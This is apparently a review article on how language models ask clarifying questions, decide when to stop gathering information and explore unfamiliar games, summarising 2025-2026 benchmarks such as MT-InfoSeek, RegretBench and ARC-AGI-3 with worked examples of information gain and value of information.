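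Nearly 97% of the logic problems have more than one minimal sufficient set, but Huang and colleagues designated one set for each problem and barred the model from asking for the alternatives. The designated sets tend to require longer chains of reasoning. In reruns with other sets and three missing facts, the share of conversations that obtained enough information rose by as much as 7.2 points, although most of the changes were no larger than the variation between ordinary reruns. The exact percentages depend somewhat on how Huang and colleagues built the test, but the effect is too small to explain the general difficulty.

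#### When more missing facts make no difference

The school arithmetic problems in MT-InfoSeek extend those in QuestBench, and several models have almost nothing left to gain on them. With four numbers missing, GPT-5-mini obtained enough information in 99.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 98.0%. These problems make up more than half of MT-InfoSeek, so its size overstates how much it can reveal about strong models. (Two gpt-oss models did worse. gpt-oss-120B managed only 60.1%, apparently because it stopped too early when it could ask for just one number per turn.)

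Huang and colleagues therefore wrote harder arithmetic problems, with irrelevant quantities and longer chains of equations. GPT-5-mini obtained everything it needed in every problem, whether one number was missing or four.

The difficulty evidently depends on more than the number of missing facts. In arithmetic, a model can work backwards from the target through the equations and list every input without a value. It needs each of those inputs regardless of the others' values. The logic problems often offer several routes to the same conclusion, so whether one missing fact matters can depend on another missing fact. This probably explains why the same model could handle four missing numbers but misjudge two missing facts about Alice.

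### Asking one question at a time

The main part of MT-InfoSeek is a conversation in which the model, at each turn, either asks for the value of one variable or gives its answer. Most tasks have a limit of ten turns. Huang and colleagues measure final accuracy, which is whether the answer is right, and final sufficiency, which is whether the known facts and the oracle's replies leave only one possible value for the target.

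The animal game shows how answering correctly differs from having enough information. Suppose the hidden animal is the turtle, and the model learns that it lays eggs and has no gills. If the model then says "turtle", its answer is correct but premature, because the penguin was still possible. If it also learns that the animal has no feathers but says "penguin", it has enough information and has drawn the wrong conclusion.

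The table gives results for logic problems with three missing facts. The fourth column, calculated from the second, shows how often a model would be right if it always answered correctly when it had enough information and tossed a coin when it didn't.

| Model | Final sufficiency, % | Final accuracy, % | Accuracy expected with coin tosses, % | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 4.7 |
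| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 90.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.3 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 3.7 |

Final accuracy overstates how well the weaker questioners gather information. Qwen3-30B answered 62% of the problems correctly but had gathered enough information to determine the answer in only 28%. GPT-5 almost always obtained enough information, but in 82% of these conversations it kept asking questions after the answer was already determined.

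Some models stop asking questions too soon. To see how much this matters, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions, and told it to ask another. The model still chose its own questions and could stop any time after the third. Final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B. The gains for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-mini were small enough that they could be due to chance. Qwen3-30B could therefore find many of the facts it needed when it had to continue, but it didn't do so on its own. Requiring three questions also reveals roughly how much information is missing, so it isn't a remedy for ordinary use.

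A poor first question did little harm if a good one followed. For problems with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which only the second did. Final sufficiency differed by less than ten percentage points for all 14 models, and by less than five for 12 of them. The comparison excludes conversations in which both questions missed, so it shows that models can recover but not how often they do. The test also had no penalty for asking questions, whereas an unnecessary blood test could matter to a patient.

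Models often obtained more of the information they needed when they asked questions over several turns than when they asked the same number in a batch. The museum example suggests why, since someone who learns the day first has to ask for only one of the two other details, the visitor's age or home town, instead of asking for both in advance.

#### Does the order of questions matter?

Medical diagnosis has this branching structure. Huang and colleagues took 59 diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines and hid the last few findings on each route. In an example on their project page, a patient has pain in the upper limb. If the pain is worst in the hand, the doctor next asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, but if it is worst in the forearm, the next question is different.

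In conversations where GPT-5-mini obtained all three missing findings, it made the right recommendation 82% of the time when its questions followed the order of the pathway, compared with 62% when they didn't (about 60 conversations in each group). This comparison doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' claim that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy. The models chose their own order, and a model that has learned the pathway is more likely both to ask in sequence and to interpret the findings correctly.

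A second experiment suggests that knowledge explains at least part of the difference. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all 59 pathways to consult, its accuracy with three missing findings rose from 56% to 88%. It obtained every needed finding in about 70% of its conversations, up from about a third. The gap between right and wrong order shrank to five points (98% against 93%), though only 15 conversations were in the wrong order. For gpt-oss-20B, a larger gap of 12 points remained (75% against 63%). Isolating the effect of order would require giving the same model the same findings in different sequences.

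These results also make it hard to treat the medical scores as measures of information-seeking, because a model that hasn't learned the guideline can't identify which finding matters next, even if it readily asks questions.

### Are asking and answering separate abilities?

Huang and colleagues conclude that information-seeking "dissociates from answer generation". If they are right, a test that supplies all the facts can't replace one that requires the model to find them. Their best evidence comes from logic problems. Qwen3-30B solved 97.6% of the problems missing three facts when it was given those facts at the start, and Qwen3.5-27B solved all of them, so the two would score nearly the same on a single-turn test. When they had to ask, Qwen3-30B obtained enough information in 27.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 71.3%.

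This supports the central claim about single-turn scores, but it doesn't show that the skills are separate. The completed problems are easy yes-or-no questions on which many models score close to 100%, so the scores vary too little to predict much. Harder complete problems might have separated the two models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the Gemini models can't be compared in this way because they have no published scores on the completed problems.

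Choosing a question may also be a harder use of the same reasoning needed to solve a problem. A model solving a completed problem follows the consequences of one set of facts, but to decide what to ask, it has to consider what would follow from each possible reply. If this is the main difference, more thinking should help, and it did when three facts were missing. Final sufficiency rose from 50.5% at medium reasoning effort to 81.8% at high effort for gpt-oss-20B, and from 68.8% to 90.3% for gpt-oss-120B. The modest correlations between solving and asking in QuestBench also suggest that the skills overlap.

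Asking may not be a single ability, and a high score for it in one subject may be a poor guide to performance in another. On logic tasks, GPT-5 reached a final sufficiency of 95.5%, against 38.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order reversed on gene regulation tasks, in which a model asks whether particular genes are initially active and works out the stable state that the network will reach. With four missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained enough information in 90.6% of these tasks and GPT-5 in 62.8%. Gemini ran in fewer settings than the other models, but a difference of this size is hard to dismiss.

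#### Different models reading the same dialogue

For the other half of the claim, Huang and colleagues used finished Twenty Questions dialogues. They gave several models the same dialogue, including every question and reply, and each model had to name the hidden object without asking anything more. Because the models had identical evidence, any difference in their answers had to come from how they used it. Stronger models named the object more reliably.

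The original games support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues measured each question's expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty it would bring. On a set of 111 common animals, places, foods and objects, Gemini 3 Flash asked less informative questions than GPT-5-mini but named 53 of them, while GPT-5-mini named 47. On a second set of 200 objects, GPT-5-mini asked the less informative questions but named 76, while Gemini named 66. Neither lead is large enough to rule out luck, so the experiment with shared dialogues is better evidence.

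This result shows that good questions don't guarantee a good answer, but it doesn't show that skill at asking and skill at answering vary independently, since the models that read a dialogue best might also ask the best questions. Testing that would also require the reverse arrangement, in which one model answers from dialogues that different models conducted. Final sufficiency doesn't help here, because a player of Twenty Questions can invent any question, so there is no fixed list of variables to check.

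Asking and answering can clearly fail separately, but the evidence for this comes from different kinds of task. In logic tasks, models that can answer well differ greatly in what they find out, while in Twenty Questions, models with the same information draw different conclusions from it. The gene tasks come closest to showing both differences. When one fact was missing, Qwen3-4B obtained enough information in 69% of the tasks that asked for the stable state but answered only 55% correctly, whereas GPT-5 scored about 96% on both measures. These results are a good reason to score asking and answering separately, but it remains unproven that they are distinct abilities.

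It also matters less for logic than one might expect. The coin-toss column in the table is within three points of every model's actual accuracy, so final accuracy ranks those seven models almost the same way as final sufficiency. In logic, the extra measure mainly shows how many correct answers were guesses. Qwen3-Next-80B, which is not in the table, is an exception. It was right in only 28% of cases, well below what coin tosses would give, perhaps because it often failed to produce a usable answer.

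Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, reported a sharp divide between models' ability to reason from given information and their ability to reason when they must ask for it. On their benchmark, AR-Bench, models frequently failed "to acquire or leverage the information needed to solve tasks". Failing to get information and failing to use it are different faults, and a final score alone doesn't show which occurred. Further training and more elaborate search methods brought only modest gains.

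How far these results apply to current models is uncertain. The only questioners Huang and colleagues tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, two Gemini 3 models, and open-weight models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as oracles or to check an oracle's replies. GPT-5 was close to the maximum on logic, as GPT-5-mini was on arithmetic, so newer models may find both easy. GPT-5 was further from the maximum on the gene tasks with four missing facts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 90% on them.

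## Choosing a useful question and knowing when to stop

A model that detects missing facts still has to choose which one to ask about and, after each reply, whether to ask again or answer. Two measures help with these decisions. Expected information gain is how much a question would reduce uncertainty on average, and value of information is how much the answer to it would improve the result.

### How much a reply reveals

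Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

In a guessing game with eight equally likely objects, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the objects into two groups of four leaves four candidates whatever the answer, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The question's information gain is 1 bit, and three questions that each halve the candidates identify the object.

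Asking about a single object ("Is it the teapot?") splits them one against seven. The reply is "yes" one time in eight, and then no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven objects remain, with an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the question gains only about 0.54 bits. In general, the expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H(before asking) − Σ P(a) · H(after reply a),

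where the sum runs over the possible replies.

A question with an unpredictable reply can still have no information gain. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. It also describes an illustrative game in which the model has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. Asking "Is he European?" gains 0.80 bits. The reply to "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is about as unpredictable, but the question gains only 0.01 bits, because even a player who knew the man's identity could not predict the reply.

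### When information is worth having

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a swim costs at the local pool. The pool charges £4 on weekdays and £6 at weekends, and the person is equally likely to mean a weekday morning, a weekday afternoon, a weekend morning or a weekend afternoon. "Weekday or weekend?" and "Morning or afternoon?" both split the four readings in half, so both gain 1 bit of information about what the person means. But the answer to the second question rules out two readings but neither price, so a chatbot that learns the swim is in the morning still has to guess between £4 and £6.

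Value of information captures this difference:

VoI(q) = expected score after hearing the reply − expected score when answering now.

If the right price scores 1 and the wrong one 0, the chatbot's expected score from guessing is ½. Asking "Weekday or weekend?" raises the expected score to 1, so that question is worth ½, while asking "Morning or afternoon?" leaves it at ½ and is worth nothing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of valuing questions to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

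In this example, one could fix information gain by measuring uncertainty about the price instead of the visit. That fix doesn't help when a fact changes the numbers but not the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) describes a planning task in which a model has to choose the most profitable blend of candy, but its records contain outdated ingredient prices. With the old price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit appears to be $3,250 instead of $2,800. The best blend is the same either way, so asking about that price doesn't help the model decide. The maltose price does change the best blend, and without knowing it, even the safest choice could fall about 9% short of the best profit.

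Information gain also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If one dinner guest in fifty has a nut allergy, asking a guest about it gains only 0.14 bits on average, but it may be the cook's most important question.

Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to calculate the value of each hidden fact in 43 planning tasks, and paired many of the useful facts with useless ones that sounded just as important. In a ride-planning task, for example, one vehicle had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan, and another by 10:40, which did not. The four models they tested discovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't. The models could also run optimisation software, so they could have checked before asking which constraints would change the plan.

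### The rule for asking

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a question costs c in the same units. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Answering now has an expected score of p. If the reply is certain to settle the answer, asking first has an expected score of 1 − c. The model should therefore ask when 1 − c > p, which means

c < 1 − p.

In the pool example, p is ½, so asking is worthwhile unless the inconvenience of the question outweighs half the benefit of a right answer. If nine people in ten meant a weekday, p would be 0.9 and the limit would drop to a tenth of that benefit.

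If the reply only raises the chance of a right answer from p to r, the limit becomes r − p. If the reply guarantees a right answer but a wrong answer does damage D, answering now is worth p − (1 − p)D and the limit becomes (1 − p)(1 + D). For example, suppose a model is 90% sure which files to delete, and deleting the wrong ones would do nine times as much harm as deleting the right ones would do good. The limit is then 1, so the model should ask unless asking would cancel out the whole benefit of deleting the right files.

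The user may also be able to correct a wrong answer. If a correction lowers the score by d and always leads to the right answer, answering now has an expected score of 1 − (1 − p)d, and asking is better only when c < (1 − p)d. This is never true if a correction lowers the score no more than a question does, so guessing and letting the user correct any mistake is then at least as good as asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that applies this kind of reasoning to language models. A model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. REVOIR asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In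 a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it needed only about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, it often answered without asking first.

That result depends on users noticing mistakes and on corrections working as well as the formula assumes. In Laban and colleagues' split conversations, models that guessed early tended to keep parts of the guess, which suggests that corrections often don't work that well.

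A practical advantage of the rule is that it doesn't need a fixed confidence level below which the model should ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule with hand-tuned confidence levels in Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and found that the rule did at least as well as the best of them.

#### Looking only one question ahead

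REVOIR estimates the value of asking a single question and then acting, and this estimate can be wrong when two facts are useful only together. In Tang and colleagues' ride-planning task, learning about a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to a planner who has only the outdated records. Once the planner has the other hidden facts, not knowing the limit can reduce the result by 14% of what is achievable. A model that looks only one question ahead would therefore assign no value to asking about the limit at the start.

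*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a program decides how many tools to give a model before it starts work. If the program looks only one step ahead, another tool is worth adding when the expected improvement is at least as large as the tool's cost. When a task succeeds only with every required tool, the improvement is the chance that this tool is the only one still missing. If two are missing, neither seems worth adding, because the task would still fail with only one of them.

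They also explain why a model can't decide when to stop just from its confidence that it has enough tools. Suppose a model is 60% confident that its set is complete, and adding another tool carries a penalty of 0.1. The tool is worth adding if it has a 30% chance of completing the set, but not if it has a 5% chance. Similarly, a model with a 40% chance of being wrong has no reason to ask a question if nobody can tell it anything useful.

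### Calculating the best question

Most language models simply write their next question. At ICLR 2026, Choudhury and colleagues presented a method that explicitly calculates which question to ask. At each turn, the model lists possible answers, and a check removes any that contradict an earlier reply. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each reply would be if each remaining answer were correct. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's information gain and selects the question with the highest.

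They tested this on Twenty Questions with six models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. A second language model answered the questions. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply letting the model write its own questions.

| GPT-4o, success in % | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own questions | 45 | 45 | 34 |
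| Reasons before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Full method, but with unchecked possibilities | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method, but the model picks the question by judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The calculation clearly helps, since GPT-4o did much worse when it used its own judgement to pick from the same kind of candidate questions. But it only helps if the list of possibilities is sound. When the list included possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than it did with no method at all.

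Twenty Questions also suits information gain unusually well, because every object is a different answer, so any question that separates objects helps identify the right one. When Choudhury and colleagues had models ask five questions about a simulated user's taste in films and then recommend ten films, the method still helped, but models that wrote their own questions were harder to outperform.

#### Questions and shots in Battleship

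Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, also an ICLR 2026 paper, adapted Battleship to study the choice between asking and acting. Two players use an eight-by-eight board. The Captain can't see the ships and, each turn, either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, which the Spotter, who can see the ships, answers. A game allows at most 15 questions and 40 shots. After recording 126 games between 42 people, they had language models play Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as Spotter.

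Grand and colleagues' program samples boards that fit everything the Captain knows. It turns each candidate question into a few lines of Python and runs that code on the sampled boards to see how evenly the question splits them. They assume that one reply in ten is wrong, so even a question that splits the boards in half gains only 0.53 bits.

The program decides whether to ask or fire by comparing the chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the expected chance after the best question. If the best shot has a 50% chance now and an expected 60% chance after a question, the Captain asks, because 0.95 times 60% is 57%. This is a value-of-information rule that looks one step ahead, and the 0.95 acts as a small penalty for delay.

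Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, beat people in 8% of comparisons on its own and in 82% with the full program. With the program, it also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. The combined system achieved these wins using a hand-written sampler for the rules of Battleship, and no such sampler exists for what a stranger might mean by a vague request. The human players were ordinary volunteers from an online recruitment site, and Pepe told MIT News that expert players are still hard for every model to beat.

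Better questions alone hardly improved the weaker models' play. Questions that could reveal nothing had made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, and these nearly disappeared. But the two models' scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy of fire with the share of ship squares hit. When the program also chose where and when to fire, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. The weaker models apparently failed to use the replies they received, much as GPT-4o did in Twenty Questions when nothing removed possibilities that contradicted the answers.

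Stronger players asked fewer questions. People and GPT-5 asked about eight per game and kept some for later, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15 and tended to ask them all at the start. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help and did not improve significantly when the program chose its questions or shots. In this game at least, a newer model seems to have learned much of the strategy without needing a separate program to guide it.

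### Scoring the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced RegretBench, which scores questions and answers together. Each task is an ambiguous request with several hidden intents. For example, someone asks for the main actors in the film *Red Dust*, but several films have that title. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program identifies which distinction each question is about, such as the film's year, and a simulated user replies according to the hidden intent.

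The reward for a conversation is

R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the model settles on the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is a deduction for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and P covers penalties for things like irrelevant questions or questions asked after the intent is already clear. Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's. The planner knows the possible intents and how they differ, but not which one is right.

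Normalised regret divides this loss by the planner's advantage over the no-interaction baseline, which is the best policy that answers at once. A value of 0 matches the planner, 1 matches the baseline, and anything above 1 is worse than not asking. The table shows results with a cooperative user. The fifth column adds the average token charge back to the reward.

| Model | Success, % | Questions per conversation | Reward | Reward without token charge | Normalised regret |
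|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 79.9 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74.5 | 4.1 | −4.24 | 0.35 | 8.75 |

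GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and earned a much lower reward. K2 Think V2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash also had similar success rates, but their rewards differed by almost five points.

Most of that gap comes from the penalty for length. Ta and colleagues don't state how large the penalty is per token, but it lowered K2 Think V2's score by 4.58 points on average and DeepSeek's by 0.10. Without it, the top two models keep their places and K2 Think V2 is still last, because it asked four questions per conversation and collected many other penalties. The order in between changes a good deal. GPT-5 Mini rises from ninth of the 16 entries to fourth, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout shrinks by about half. The ranking of most models therefore depends on how much one thinks a long message burdens the reader.

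The token penalty also affects the regret figures. Each model's reward and regret add up to the planner's score, which is close to 1, so the planner's questions must incur almost no penalty. No model that writes ordinary sentences could match that. About 0.14 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's regret of 0.34 comes from the token penalty, and the rest reflects wrong intents and poor questions.

Asking questions was clearly worthwhile in these tasks. K2-V2, a different model from K2 Think V2, asked about two questions per thousand conversations and found the right intent only 39% of the time. But Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible and affects the answer, so a model that always asks one question does well. The benchmark shows whether a model stops asking once it has enough information, but not whether it would answer a clear request without asking a question.

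#### Vague and contradictory users

Ta and colleagues also tested two models with simulated users who gave incomplete or conflicting replies. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate hardly changed, at 77.5% with cooperative users, 77.4% with vague ones and 76.9% with contradictory ones. But it needed 2.0 questions with vague users and 2.5 with contradictory ones, up from 1.6 with cooperative users, and its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49 respectively.

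Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse. It asked roughly twice as many questions with either kind of difficult user, its success rate fell from 71% to 67%, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43 with vague users and 0.40 with contradictory ones. With contradictory users its normalised regret was 1.0, so under these penalties for asking it did no better than if it had answered immediately.

In a separate test of three models on 377 product searches, none clearly beat the no-interaction baseline. Llama 4 Maverick was level with it, at 0.99, and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse, at 2.01. The penalty for words matters here too, because these conversations were longer.

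### Stopping too soon

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn a request into a database query. For instance, someone who asks for a ranking of products may not say whether to rank them by sales or profit. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, could inspect the database and question a simulated user. The main test had 171 requests, with an average of 3.6 missing or unclear points per request. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the agent could handle once it had every clarification.

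The agent's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 74.3% when it could inspect and ask questions, but it asked only 2.3 questions on average. In 40% of all cases, it failed to ask about at least one unclear point but still wrote a correct query. In another 17%, it missed at least one point and got the query wrong.

Li and colleagues told the agent how many questions to ask, to test whether it had been stopping too early. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, though with diminishing returns. When told to ask ten, the agent asked about 9.5 on average, of which 4.8 concerned a known unclear point, 2.9 concerned something unimportant and 1.8 had no available answer. There were only 3.6 unclear points on average, so some of the 4.8 must have repeated a point already asked about.

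The eight extra questions raised the share of correct queries by 24 percentage points, so each question added about 0.03 of a correct query on average. Under the rule for asking, that gain justifies the questions when a company will base its budget on the report, but not when the user is just curious.

The agent often stopped before asking everything it had thought to ask. When Li and colleagues had it write a list of questions first, it planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. Models underestimated how much was missing in Huang and colleagues' logic problems, but that can't explain why an agent drops questions it has already written down. Li and colleagues found that the agent often became confident after a few replies or a look at the data. Giving it all the database information at the start made it ask even fewer questions, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%.

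Their remedy, PlanPool, stores the planned questions outside the conversation. The agent can add or drop questions, but it can't submit a query until it has dealt with every one. With PlanPool, the agent asked about 87.5% of the unclear points, up from 80.8% with an ordinary written plan, and its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 requests, the agent also asked about more of the unclear points with PlanPool, but its accuracy was 67.1%, the same as with no plan.

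Li and colleagues count a correct query as properly grounded only if the agent asked about every unclear point. This is stricter than the rule for when to ask, since an agent that is 95% sure someone wants the best-selling products first may be right not to ask. For a large share of correct queries, the agent left some unclear points unasked, which suggests that many of those points were easy to guess. The 24-point gain from forcing agents to ask questions is better evidence that they stop too soon, because it shows that asking improved the results.

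### Carrying on too long

The opposite mistake is to keep searching when the searches return nothing useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that require two facts, a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only paragraphs about other subjects. The researchers asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful.

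All seven agents labelled the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the agents stopped and answered in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only one of 284 cases. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, it was right in 114 of those cases, because it could often answer without the tool.

The obvious objection is that the agents had no reason to stop. Their instructions mentioned neither the limit nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several ways of telling them more:

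- With the limit stated, the three smallest models mostly answered on the last permitted action. When the limit doubled to 16 actions, they used about twice as many searches with no gain in accuracy.
- With a price of 0.05 per search, against 1 for a correct answer, the small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, but whether it stopped had little to do with the evidence.
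- With an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row, some models followed it in part and others ignored it.

The rule worked when the harness applied it. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every option except answering. Averaged over working, broken and recovering tools, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the four open-weight models also improved. The limit of five suits this test because the broken tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the same rule can force an answer just before the useful result arrives.

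PlanPool works in much the same way. In both studies the model's own judgement, whether a list of open questions or a verdict on a search result, was good enough to improve the outcome, but the model didn't reliably act on it until the surrounding software forced it to. Misjudging what they have is therefore unlikely to be the only reason agents stop at the wrong time. A later section considers whether the rewards used in training are part of the cause.

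More reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a broken tool, up from 11% without it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model gave up on 47% of questions before seeing any real result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as they used more effort. More effort did help on Huang and colleagues' logic problems, perhaps because the instructions already stated that facts were missing.

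Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in Zhang and colleagues' study, was the only one that stopped partly in response to the evidence without being prompted to. It still used up its limit on 45% of the questions where the five-result rule would have stopped it. When the rule was applied, its success rate with a broken tool rose from 40% to 51%.

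## Running experiments in an unfamiliar environment

When a model asks a person a badly chosen question, the person may still provide the information it needs. For example, if a chatbot asks "Morning or afternoon?" about a swim, the user may reply "Saturday morning", which includes the day the chatbot needs to determine the price. In an experiment, the environment returns only the result of the action, so an agent that chooses the wrong action learns only what that action does.

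Actions can also be irreversible. An agent that learns what a refuelling station does by using it may need that fuel later, whereas asking about a price doesn't change it. The agent must also form its own hypotheses. In QuestBench, the model picked from a list of possible questions, but a player in an unknown game has no list of what might matter and may not know what counts as winning.

### From a guess to a rule

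Poisoner is one of twenty text games in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The player chooses dishes for a king and sees whether he accepts them. The menus change, but the king's tastes stay the same.

In a simplified version, the king accepts a dish that is hot, salty and sour. The player suspects that he insists on one of these qualities but doesn't know which. Each hypothesis predicts how he will react to the next dish:

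| Next dish | He insists on heat | He insists on salt | He insists on sourness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, salty and sour again | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Only hot | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Only salty | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Serving the same kind of dish again is safe but gives no information, because all three hypotheses predict the same reaction. A dish that is only hot distinguishes the heat hypothesis from the other two. If the king accepts it, he insists on heat, and if he rejects it, heat is ruled out.

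Suppose the king rejects it, and then rejects a dish that is only salty. The player concludes that the king requires a sour dish and picks one that is only sour from the next menu. The king rejects that too, which rules out all three hypotheses, so the player has to think of new ones. The king may want two of the qualities together, or all three. Any of these would fit all four results, so the player has to start testing again.

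Models differ in how well they follow this loop. In one run of the real game, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its first five attempts, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, ruled out temperature and then tested saltiness.

The circuit task from Badola and colleagues was an earlier test of this kind, from 2025. It was simpler in one respect, because a circuit with a few yes-or-no inputs has a limited number of possible output tables. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 32.2% and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash only 7.2%.

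### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 games with no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural signs such as green for "go", so that players would have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

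The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the level scores

(h / a)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human count. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking is free, but actions spent on exploring count as much as those spent on winning. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

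In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by finishing only the first level of about one game in thirteen at human pace. These models were therefore failing to make progress, not just playing inefficiently.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The result shows that some people can solve each game, but not that an ordinary person would solve all of them.

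#### What went wrong in the failed runs

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their replays. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never concluded that to reproduce the target pattern, it should turn the container the right way and then dip it.

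Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing things that would only matter in Breakout.

Success could be misleading too. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but acting on it was still enough to finish the level. In the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept this theory and never recovered. It had moved from the guess step of the loop to the use step without running a test that could have proved the guess wrong.

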